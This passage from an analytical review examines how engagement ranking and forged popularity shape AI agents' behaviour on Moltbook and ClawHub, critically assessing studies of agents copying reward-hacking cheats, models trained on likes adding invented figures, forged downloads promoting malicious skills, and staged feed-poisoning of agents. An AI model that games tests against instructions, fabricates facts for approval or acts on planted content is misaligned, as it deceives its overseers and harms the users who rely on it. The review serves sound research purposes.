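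Platforms can also deliberately use exposure to reward creators. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model a platform funded by advertising. They find that its most profitable algorithm recommends some posts that readers would be better off skipping, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more. This holds even when the platform knows exactly what each reader wants.

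All three models assume that authors respond rationally to incentives. Immorlica et al. and Hron et al. also assume that authors know the audience and can make exactly the content they intend. That is unrealistic for most people, but may be less so for an agent that can read a published formula and draft fifty versions of a post in a minute.

Most evidence that authors respond to real changes in ranking rules is anecdotal. Hron and colleagues cite press reports about a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. According to these reports, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content, and negative political messaging increased in Poland. The reports concern a real feed and real authors, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as an approaching election.

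### Training on an audience's choices

A company that wants more engagement can train a language model to write like posts that did well, without understanding the ranking rule. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this for sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts, using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.

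In the social media task, the model read a news article and wrote two posts about it, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated readers then wrote down what they thought of each post and chose one to like. Each reader was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing a character described in a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

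El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on only the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. Their second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each reader had written about the two posts. The idea is that comments show which parts of a post worked, which votes don't.

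They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked each post for "disinformation", which El and Zou defined as any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the article. They repeated everything with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education level, income and type of home area. The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, and how the percentage of flagged posts changed.

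| Model and method | Win-rate gain, biographies | Flagged posts, biographies | Win-rate gain, demographics | Flagged posts, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 points | 1.66% → 3.97% | 2.4 points | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% | 5.7 points | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 points | 7.78% → 6.64% | 5.1 points | 5.86% → 4.39% |
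| Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% | 5.8 points | 5.86% → 5.66% |

The best-known result, in the second row, is that text feedback with the biographical audience raised Qwen's win rate by 7.5 points and the share of flagged posts by 189%. But that increase is the largest of eight changes, and in five of them disinformation fell as the model became more popular. The social media results therefore don't show that competing for likes generally makes a model less accurate.

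The results for other kinds of text are more consistent. The share of election speeches with populist language rose in all eight comparisons, from 21–27% before training to 24–30% afterwards. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose in all eight, though from a very low starting point. Across all tasks, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the biographical audience but only 13 of 20 with the demographic one.

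Large percentage increases can also come from small numbers of posts. Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% means about 49 flagged posts instead of 17. Llama's 40% rise in posts that encourage unsafe behaviour is an increase of about four posts in a thousand.

The disinformation check is also narrow. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but by design it ignores false claims that contain no number. When El and Zou compared 20 of its labels with human judgements, the label was wrong for one of the ten flagged posts and one of the ten unflagged posts. If one in ten of all unflagged posts were mislabelled, the check would have missed about a hundred cases, far more than it found in Qwen's posts. Ten examples are too few to tell whether the true rate is close to that.

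It is also unclear how much of the change came from the audience. El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version. Also training a model on randomly chosen posts of its own would show what this kind of training does when nobody's preferences guide it. The audience probably had some effect, since the same method changed Qwen's posts differently for different audiences.

The four combinations of model and audience started with between 1.7% and 7.8% of posts flagged, and after text feedback all four had between 4.8% and 5.7%. This convergence may be a coincidence, or it could mean that the simulated readers preferred a moderate number of added figures. If they did, more training wouldn't keep making the posts less accurate. Finding out would take several successive rounds of training, and El and Zou ran only one.

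These readers saw only the two posts, so they could not catch an invented figure. Real readers sometimes know the facts, and El and Zou say that they might penalise fabrication. In the one test with people, which covered only sales pitches, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This shows that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but not that they reward the misleading parts.

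The set-up only approximates ranking, because readers compared posts in pairs and no feed decided which posts they saw. The models were also small and much weaker than those available by late 2026. A stronger model might follow the instruction to stay accurate more reliably, or it might be better at learning what an audience will accept.

### Responding to one's own votes

People learn from likes without anyone training them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Users who received more positive feedback when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with a combined 240 participants supported the same conclusion. The pattern fits reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more frequent.

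People also adjust to what others post. According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, users were more likely to express outrage if their friends or followers did. Likes and shares influenced people with politically moderate networks particularly strongly. A ranking rule that shows outraged posts to more people could therefore affect these users most, by bringing them more likes when they express outrage.

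Molly Crockett, the senior author, called the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". The study supports part of that claim. It shows that feedback changes what people post, and Twitter's ranking algorithm influenced how much feedback a tweet received. But the researchers didn't vary the algorithm, so they couldn't measure how much outrage people would have expressed under a different one.

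Learning what ranking rewards is less straightforward for AI agents, because an agent's underlying model doesn't change when someone upvotes a post. The agent can adapt only if the votes reach its context, for instance when it checks its score and records it, or if its owner sees which posts did well and rewrites its instructions.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such adaptation in the records of 148,335 Moltbook agents from the site's first month. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% for the agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of the approval an agent has received) and about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. They conclude that rewards make agents post more, especially popular agents.

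Much of this pattern could arise from differences in how many posts agents have made. Suppose votes have no effect and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its posts. The share of its posts that come after the best one is then 0 if it has only one post, and averages 25% with two posts, 33% with three, and almost 50% with a great many. Agents with little karma tend to have posted less, so their average would be lower even if they ignored votes.

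The 60% figure for popular agents is higher than expected by chance, but it has other explanations too. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, and Moltbook's hot list kept some of them near the top for more than two weeks. An agent's most upvoted post may therefore tend to be an early one, so more of its posts would come after it.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents drifted away from their personas after their most upvoted post. They measured how similar each post was to the agent's description of itself. Posts became less similar for 71% of the 9,214 agents, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

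This result has similar problems. In a separate analysis that did not consider rewards, the researchers found that agents' posts and comments moved away from their personas during the first week, so splitting an agent's history at almost any point would show a decline. The personas also had little influence to begin with. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's persona more closely than 95% of random pairings did, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

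Spam may also explain some of the drift. In the data, 57% of posts belonged to mbc-20, a scheme in which agents claimed tokens by posting short lines of code. On 9 February 2026 alone, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of that day's total. Because the calculation counts all of an agent's posts, an agent that wrote a popular introduction in its first week and then started claiming tokens would look as if its success had changed what it wrote.

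The Moltbook evidence is much weaker than the evidence on people, although it comes from a real platform with ranked feeds. An agent can also drift from its persona without becoming manipulative. An experimenter could test the effect of votes directly by giving extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts and comparing their authors' later posts with those of other agents.

### Copying what others do

Agents can also learn from each other's successes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used controlled experiments to study how reward hacking spreads among agents that write software. Reward hacking means cheating by exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

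Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

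Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. An automatic system labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Even with no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence in the team instructions explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence and with an empty file, 4 of 68 cheated. A later experiment isolated the effect of an example more cleanly. With no cheat in the file, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and adding one accepted cheat raised that to 96%. The same addition raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

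Agents copied the method but not the text. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Selection can therefore spread a type of content even if a filter removes every exact copy. Copying of methods rather than wording may also explain why these effects look so much larger than the slight convergence in wording that Usman and Williamson measured among agents with a ranked feed.

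Vaid also tested different labels on the same cheat. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. That fell to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Approval makes agents more willing to copy a cheat, but seeing a working example is often enough.

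On a forum, this would mean that other agents can still learn a trick from a downvoted or flagged post as long as it stays visible. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. Warnings from other agents did help when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

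Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The odds of cheating grew by a factor of about 1.5 per round, between the factors of 1.3 and 1.69 in the worked example of manipulative posts.

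Agents always saw the same neighbours, so no ranking rule contributed to this growth. Copying alone can therefore make a bad practice more common. Ranking could speed this up, because a shared feed that put accepted work at the top could show one early cheat to the whole network at once instead of to six neighbours.

How long the lesson lasts depends on what the agent remembers. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the shares were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An agent that keeps one long conversation going, as OpenClaw agents did with their heartbeat runs, might retain more.

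Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance may depend on the setting, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, this kind of copying would be much less common on a platform where most agents run on a resistant model.

These experiments also differ from a forum because every honest program failed a test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. On a forum, an honest post can rank well, so authors should have less reason to copy manipulative posts unless those regularly fill the top places and honest ones don't.

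### Posts as training data

Copying can also happen between generations of models. Developers train language models on text from the web, and Moltbook's posts are public, so what agents write there could influence future models. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days.

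The researchers measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The original model chose the correct answer 36.6% of the time. After the most intensive training on Moltbook posts, that fell to 18.7%. To measure alignment, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions and had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, score the answers out of 100. The average score fell from 93 to 80 after medium-intensity training.

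Brach and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of Reddit posts, and the effects were similar. Accuracy fell to 21.4% after the most intensive training, and alignment fell to 75 after medium training. After the lightest training, Reddit posts had reduced accuracy slightly more than Moltbook posts had. The damage seems to come from training on social media posts in general, and perhaps on any large body of unfiltered text, rather than on agents' posts in particular.

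The alignment scores are also erratic. With the most intensive Moltbook training, the score was back up to 92.5, almost where it started, and the medium version's margin of error was about ±15 points. These figures don't clearly show that more exposure to Moltbook makes a model less aligned.

Brach and colleagues describe a loop in which agreeable posts rise in Moltbook's rankings, collect upvotes and lead agents to seek approval even more. If they are right, the ranking might favour flattery over outrage, since anger was the main emotion in only 63 of the posts. But they didn't test the loop, and they trained their model on all the posts they had collected, upvoted or not. To find out what ranking contributes, they could train one copy of the model on the most upvoted posts and another on an equal number of random posts from the same days.

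## How popularity is forged

A ranking rule counts every vote or download equally, whatever produced it. Someone who controls many accounts or finds a flaw in the counter can therefore promote a post or tool that nobody likes, without learning what an audience wants. Security researchers have tried this on ClawHub and Moltbook with harmless payloads, and skills published by criminals have been among ClawHub's most downloaded.

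### False downloads on ClawHub

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. Anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked. O'Reilly then used a script to add more than 4,000 fake downloads. The skill reached the top of the download chart, according to the technology news site The Stack, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the test.

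The download counter did not limit how fast requests could arrive or check for repeat downloads by the same person. O'Reilly told The Stack that the site's interface encouraged users to sort by popularity, and 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes the download count as the site's way of showing people which skills were safe.

By March 2026, ClawHub limited the rate of requests and counted at most one download of a skill per hour from the same user or address. But *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, explains that ClawHub's developers had accidentally left open a second route to the counter that skipped every check. Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 false downloads of it. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six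 days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies, and each time it sent the researchers only a username and a domain name. They reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

The 3,900 figure counts runs, not installations, so one busy agent could account for dozens of them. Neither test included a similar skill with an honest count, so nobody knows how many of the downloads the forgery caused. Still, a new skill with no downloads would probably have attracted few users in a week.

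Malicious skills also became popular. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 of them, found around the start of February. Most posed as useful tools, often for cryptocurrency trading, and tricked users into installing software that steals passwords and wallet keys. A single account published 354 of the skills, which together had almost 7,000 downloads and included some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. The security company Snyk found another malicious skill, named "clawhub" after the registry, that had 7,743 downloads when ClawHub removed it on 3 February.

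It isn't clear how these skills became popular. The attackers could have inflated their counts, since O'Reilly had just shown how easy that was, but neither source demonstrates that they did. The account with 354 skills uploaded many near-identical copies, including 28 of one "auto-updater". Copies give an attacker more entries in search results without needing any votes, although they also split the downloads. ClawHub has since begun to screen skills, but between February and May, Unit 42, a security research team, found five malicious ones that the screening had not blocked.

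### What a false download is worth

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested attacks on a search score modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The word match compares the words in the search with those in the skill, and the meaning match compares their embeddings. If the logarithm is natural, 100 downloads add 0.37 points and 20,000 add 0.79, so the first 100 false downloads provide nearly half the benefit of 20,000. The average skill in a sample of 3,000 has 579 downloads, which add 0.51 points. A forger with 20,000 downloads is 0.28 points ahead of the average skill, which is a large lead because the meaning match can't exceed 1.

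Genuine downloads give skills some protection against newcomers. Saha and colleagues added short text to skills to improve their semantic match, gave them no downloads, and compared their scores with those of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered skills won 94% of the comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had collected downloads. An attacker who can forge downloads can avoid this drop.

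### Do agents and people follow a forged count?

People rely on download counts partly because reading code takes time and skill. An agent could read each candidate's files, but it usually starts from a name and a short description, and may choose before opening any of them.

A forged download count can mislead an agent that never sees it. Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub, received a list with each skill's name, summary and score, and picked Silverfort's own skill, explaining that it had the highest score. Downloads were part of that score, so the forged downloads raised a number that looked like a measure of relevance. This was a single trial, though, and the skill's text also contributed to the score.

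Other tests separate the possible causes a little better. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) studies agents that choose products for a user. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose the best of several products based on their specifications, but switched to a worse product after the researchers added false signs of popularity to it, such as "Amazon's Choice". *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that endorsements, ratings and reviews all influence shopping agents, but the size of each effect varies widely between models.

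A tool's position in a list also affects whether agents choose it. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between tools with identical listings, and the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Claude was an exception, favouring the second. If this holds for longer lists, forged downloads could influence even an agent that ignores popularity, by moving a skill to the top. Hashemi and colleagues point out that when early choices determine later ones, as they did in the song experiment, even a small preference for the top of the list could decide what a whole population picks.

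Wording can also influence which skill a model picks, without any forgery. Saha and colleagues offered four models a choice between two skills that did the same job, one of which had a description rewritten to make it more attractive. The models picked that one 77.6% of the time.

The best evidence on people, however, is that forging a software package's popularity does not detectably increase its real downloads over the following months. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) reports two experiments in which packages were chosen at random to receive fake stars or downloads. In the first, Shen and Sood took 622 new packages for the programming language Python and had acquaintances "star" the GitHub pages of 100 of them. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of those 100. In the second, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and 19,102 others served as a comparison.

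These are the only experiments here with a proper control group, so they are better evidence than the ClawHub demonstrations of how a number alone affects people. But Shen and Sood deliberately kept the increases small enough not to push packages onto GitHub's list of trending projects, whereas O'Reilly and Silverfort reached first place. Plausibly, a somewhat higher number next to a package persuades few developers, while a higher position brings in many who would otherwise never have seen it. The experiments also can't rule out that the larger campaigns criminals run have an effect.

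Developers may be unusually hard to fool with fake popularity, since a bad package can break their software. Shen and Sood cite an earlier experiment on a news site in which planted upvotes led to more positive ratings, except on posts about information technology. They add that developers' scrutiny is largely missing when an AI agent selects and installs packages, and propose testing how agents respond when packages' star and download counts are varied.

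### Planted votes on Moltbook

Zenity Labs wanted its harmless link, described earlier, to reach as many Moltbook agents as possible. The hot list was stuck, and the researchers estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach its top ten. They relied instead on the newest-first lists, where a post stayed visible for roughly five to ten minutes.

Each established account could post once every half-hour. At that rate, three to six accounts are enough to keep one post in view at all times, and new accounts were easy to create. A forger can therefore manipulate a newest-first feed too, but visibility there depends on how many accounts post rather than how many vote.

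The researchers first tested drafts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and skipped or even downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. Posts that told a story, raised an open question or discussed how agents are set up did better. These results suggest that agents tend to reject crude adversarial posts, and that an attacker has to write something an agent would have engaged with anyway. The tests don't show that agents prefer adversarial content.

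On the live site, the link received more than 1,600 visits. One of the posts received 19 comments from other agents and 35 upvotes, 14 of them from accounts Zenity Labs controlled. Zenity Labs planted those votes to make the post look credible to its first readers. They couldn't have raised its place in a newest-first list, and the researchers didn't compare posts with and without them, so how much they helped is unknown. Like the cryptocurrency spam, the campaign shows that adversarial content can spread without engagement ranking.

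The 14 votes would have mattered more if the hot list had followed Reddit's standard formula. If nobody downvoted the post, its 35 votes would give it log10(35), or 1.54 points, while the 21 genuine votes alone would give it 1.32. Under that formula, a post also gains one point for every 12.5 hours later it is submitted, so the extra 0.22 points would raise the post as much as submitting it about 2.8 hours later.

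Suppose the 14 forged votes arrive as soon as the post appears, while a rival posted at the same moment has one vote. The forged votes add log10(14), or 1.15 points, to the post's score, and the rival's single vote adds nothing. This puts the post about 14 hours ahead, five times the 2.8-hour advantage that the same votes give at the end. If neither post gained any more votes, an agent that requested the top ten every half-hour could see the boosted post in 28 more requests than the rival. Some of the 21 genuine votes might then exist only because of the head start, in which case 2.8 hours understates the effect of the forged votes.

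Other agents also published variations of the campaign's posts, which Zenity Labs takes as a sign that the content spread on its own. That would fit Vaid's finding that agents copy a method rather than its wording. But the evidence is three linked examples, and an owner can dictate what an agent posts.

### Detecting coordinated votes

Zenity knew which votes it had planted, but an outsider has to infer coordination from timing. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) does this for Moltbook's first 30 days, using data on 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts. It counts a post as coordinated if at least five agents commented on it or upvoted it within ten minutes, and uses Moltbook's spam marks as a further clue. It then compares each coordinated post with others from the same submolt and about the same time.

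| Comparison with matched posts | Early engagement | Later exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinated posts | +506% | +243% |
| Without accounts linked to the platform | +365% | +105% |

Coordinated posts received about six times the engagement of other posts in their first five days, and appeared in feeds more than three times as often. When accounts that help run the platform were excluded, coordinated posts appeared about twice as often as other posts.

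The engagement result follows partly from how the method defines coordination. A post needs at least five quick reactions to qualify as coordinated, and those reactions count toward its early engagement. Exposure is the more informative measure, but an interesting post can get both a burst of reactions and a good place in the feed without any coordination. Bursts are also normal on a site where the first comment typically arrives within a minute, and separate agents whose timers happen to go off in the same few minutes look much like accounts with one owner.

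The exposure data are also limited. They come from 31 feed snapshots, taken about half a day apart, which contain 3,100 sightings of posts. The main comparison includes 5,479 coordinated posts, so a large share of them can't have appeared in any snapshot. Mukherjee and colleagues tried six definitions of coordination. The main one gave the largest effects, but coordinated posts had at least double the exposure under every definition. The researchers describe their labels as weak and claim only an association between coordination and exposure.

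The average burst of activity around a post involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes, so a platform would have to act within minutes to interrupt a typical burst. Moderators who review suspicious votes once a day would find nearly all of these bursts finished.

### The Like Trap

An attacker does not need fake votes on a personalised feed, because the victim's own likes can raise the ranking of a malicious post. Xing and colleagues demonstrated this with the OASIS like score, which multiplies a post's match to the reader's profile by a bonus for similarity to posts the reader recently liked.

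The attacker in the study knows the victim's public profile and adds one batch of posts in five stages. First-stage posts match the profile closely enough to enter the feed without a bonus. Each later stage matches it less well but resembles the stage before. When the agent likes some first-stage posts, second-stage posts gain a bonus and enter the feed. Likes for those posts bring in the third stage, and so on. If a profile mentions gardening, the posts might move from pruning to fertiliser to a particular brand of fertiliser.

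The drift has a limit. Suppose the agent's recent likes are all planted posts that closely resemble each other. Another post of the same kind then has a likeness of almost 1 to them, so its bonus doubles its profile match. An ordinary post gets a smaller bonus, because it resembles the liked posts only to the extent that both resemble the profile. If s is the profile match of the last ordinary post to make the shortlist, a planted post can displace it only if its own match is at least:

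s / (2 − s²)

With s at 0.8, the limit is 0.59. A planted post with a match of 0.68 scores 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 and beats the ordinary post, which scores about 1.24 (0.8 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.68)). A planted post with a match of 0.55 scores 1.10, below the ordinary post's 1.15, and is not selected. Likes can get posts selected that would otherwise fall well short, but not posts on any subject.

Xing and colleagues tested the attack on agents with 50 different profiles, using 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the system drew ten posts at random from a shortlist of 100. The table shows when posts from the final stage first filled half the feed, and how many planted posts made the shortlist even though their profile match alone was too low to qualify them. The like rate for planted posts is a simple average across the five writing styles the researchers used.

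| Victim's model | Round when final stage filled half the feed | Planted posts let in by likes | Like rate, planted | Like rate, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 11% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 13% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 23% | 16% |

The attack worked on every model, including GPT-5.4-nano, which liked planted posts slightly less often than ordinary ones. Planted posts need only enough likes to keep the bonus going, so agents don't have to prefer them.

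One of the five writing styles added a claim that the post was trending or widely adopted. Posts in this style received about as many likes as the others, and for three of the six models they received the fewest. Agents that follow an engagement counter don't necessarily believe a post's own claim to be popular.

GPT-5.4-nano saw fewer planted posts, and saw them later, when its owner instructed it to avoid posts similar to those it had recently liked. The attack worked faster when the instructions were to favour similar posts. The researchers also ran the simulation with an OpenClaw agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and planted posts again took up a large share of the feed. That agent could only like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing, and it started each round with no memory.

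Several simplifications make the attack look easier than it would be on a live platform. There was only one user, so no one else's votes affected the ranking, and posts didn't lose rank as they aged. For an agent that checks its feed every half-hour, 179 to 247 rounds would take about four to five days. The attacker added all the posts at the start, so a feed that favoured recent posts would have pushed most of them down by then.

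The gradual approach wasn't always necessary. When only final-stage posts were planted, 40 of the 50 simulated users still came across them, because some ordinary posts were similar enough to provide the bonus. The study shows that an attacker can take over much of an agent's feed. But the planted posts in the main experiment were mild rewrites of ordinary posts on the same topics, so the study doesn't show that the agent would keep liking the posts once they became harmful.

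### An audience's taste and an attacker's budget

In the worked example of selection, manipulative posts spread because readers reacted to them 1.3 times as often as to other posts. That kind of advantage comes from the audience's taste for the content, so any author who writes such posts benefits, and the posts can keep spreading without anyone paying to promote them.

Forged popularity raises a skill in the rankings regardless of what the skill does. The 4,000 false downloads would have raised a recipe converter as far as they raised O'Reilly's skill. The ClawHub cases therefore support a version of the exposure claim, in which the extra exposure comes from falsified ranking data, but none of them supports the engagement claim.

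Budgets can still favour adversarial content, for a financial reason. Forging votes pays when:

extra readers × share who act × gain per victim > number of votes × cost per vote

Suppose 1,000 votes at 5 cents each bring a skill 2,000 extra readers, 1% of them install it, and a thief makes $10 from each install. The thief spends $50 and earns $200. The author of a free calendar tool gains little from each new user, so they have little reason to buy votes. At 25 cents each, the votes would cost $250 and the thief would lose money. The two flaws in ClawHub's counter cut the price to almost nothing, so almost any gain was enough to make cheating profitable. GitHub stars are cheap to buy, and Shen and Sood cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues which found that most fake stars promoted disguised malware.

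If content spreads because an audience likes it, many unconnected authors should take it up, and its share should keep growing after a platform deletes the fake accounts. If it spreads because someone is funding it, it should come from a few sources and fade when they stop. The malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware found look like a funded campaign, since one account published 354 of the 386.

Zenity's accounts first made sure that agents saw the posts, and the agents then responded to the versions they preferred. If other agents really did republish variants on their own initiative, those copies required nothing from the researchers, and deleting the original accounts would not have removed them.

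## What the records of Moltbook show

Moltbook's posts and vote totals are public, so outsiders can check how harmful posts fared. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined the site's first nine days, found that posts containing attacks scored six times as high as normal ones, and concluded that Moltbook's ranking system "actively amplifies adversarial content". (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied OpenClaw's heartbeat.) But the sixfold figure depends heavily on a handful of posts with implausible vote counts, and votes had little influence on what agents saw in their feeds.

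### How common harmful posts were

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days. They labelled 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious, and 1.48% explicitly malicious. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 44,376 posts from before 1 February and found that 27% were not "safe". That 27% includes an "edgy" category for boasts and mild provocation, which 10a Labs' scheme doesn't have. Without that category, the figure is 18.6%, close to 10a Labs' 18.28%.

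The totals agree much more closely than the breakdowns by category. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied Jiang and colleagues' categories to about 2.5 million posts and comments up to 9 March, and got a third, different breakdown.

| Label | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgy | 8.4% | – | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
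| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Total without edgy | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

Part of the difference comes from a burst of spam. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw repeatedly posted slogans such as "No more humans". Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 near-identical posts by this account, a tenth of everything they collected, and 86% of the toxic posts in their data appeared in one hour of that day. If their classifier labelled all the Hackerclaw spam harmful, the rate without it would be about 9%, half the published figure. 10a Labs collected almost two more weeks of posts, so the spam affected its rate less. It attributes 7,179 spam posts to Hackerclaw and a second account, probably with the same operator. Leaving these out would lower its rate only from 18.3% to 15.6%.

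The flood of spam also weakens Jiang and colleagues' finding that busier hours had a larger share of harmful posts, which they compare to people losing their individual judgement in a crowd. In the worst hour, 67% of posts were harmful. But 10a Labs' timeline shows that 4,999 of the spam posts arrived within one minute of that hour, and one script can make an hour both busy and harmful without affecting any other agent. Some of the pattern remains without that hour. Hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts averaged about 10% harmful, compared with almost none in hours with ten posts or fewer. But the quiet hours mostly came before the site became famous, so the difference could be due to a different set of accounts.

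Zerhoudi and colleagues gave each item in their much larger collection the label of the posts it most resembled among those Jiang and colleagues had already labelled. Jiang and colleagues had labelled 40% of political posts safe and 6% of economic posts malicious, but in the larger collection these shares were 0.2% and 48%. Moltbook changed over those five weeks, but probably not enough to explain these differences, so I trust the 27.6% least of the three totals.

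The most reliable figure for explicit attacks is 10a Labs' 1.48%, because a security specialist checked the posts its classifier had flagged. That rate equals about 200 malicious posts a day.

These rates describe what accounts published, whether or not agents read it. A scam that dropped out of the newest-first list within a minute counts as much as one that stayed visible for weeks.

### The sixfold score

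Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched posts and comments for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack, including prompt injection, anti-human rhetoric and social engineering (manipulating the reader instead of exploiting a technical flaw). Posts that matched had a mean score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts.

A few very high scores may account for much of the attack group's mean score of 309. The paper lists four posts as the highest-scoring on Moltbook, with titles such as "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", and describes all four as social engineering. Their scores ranged from 585,886 to 730,718 and totaled about 2.77 million. The detector found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined, so the attack group should contain at most that many posts. If the four posts are in that group, they contribute at least 174 points to its mean, or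 56%.

The paper's other averages show that the group was much smaller. Posts that mentioned cryptocurrency averaged 34.3 points and the rest averaged 96.3, which gives about 61.9 points for all 137,485 posts. If "normal" means every post the detector didn't flag, the share of attack posts, a, must satisfy:

309.3 × a + 51.3 × (1 − a) = 61.9

This gives a value of about 0.041 for a, or roughly 5,600 attack posts with 1.74 million points in total. The four top posts have 2.77 million points, and even the three lowest-scoring of them have more than 1.74 million together. At least two of the posts that the paper presents as the site's most successful attacks must therefore have counted as normal in the sixfold comparison.

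The table shows the comparison with all four posts left out. The result depends on how many of them the detector had flagged.

| Top posts flagged as attacks | Mean of other attack posts | Mean of other normal posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 30 | 10 |
| One | 179–205 | 35–36 | 5–6 |
| Two | 49–77 | 40–41 | 1.2–1.9 |

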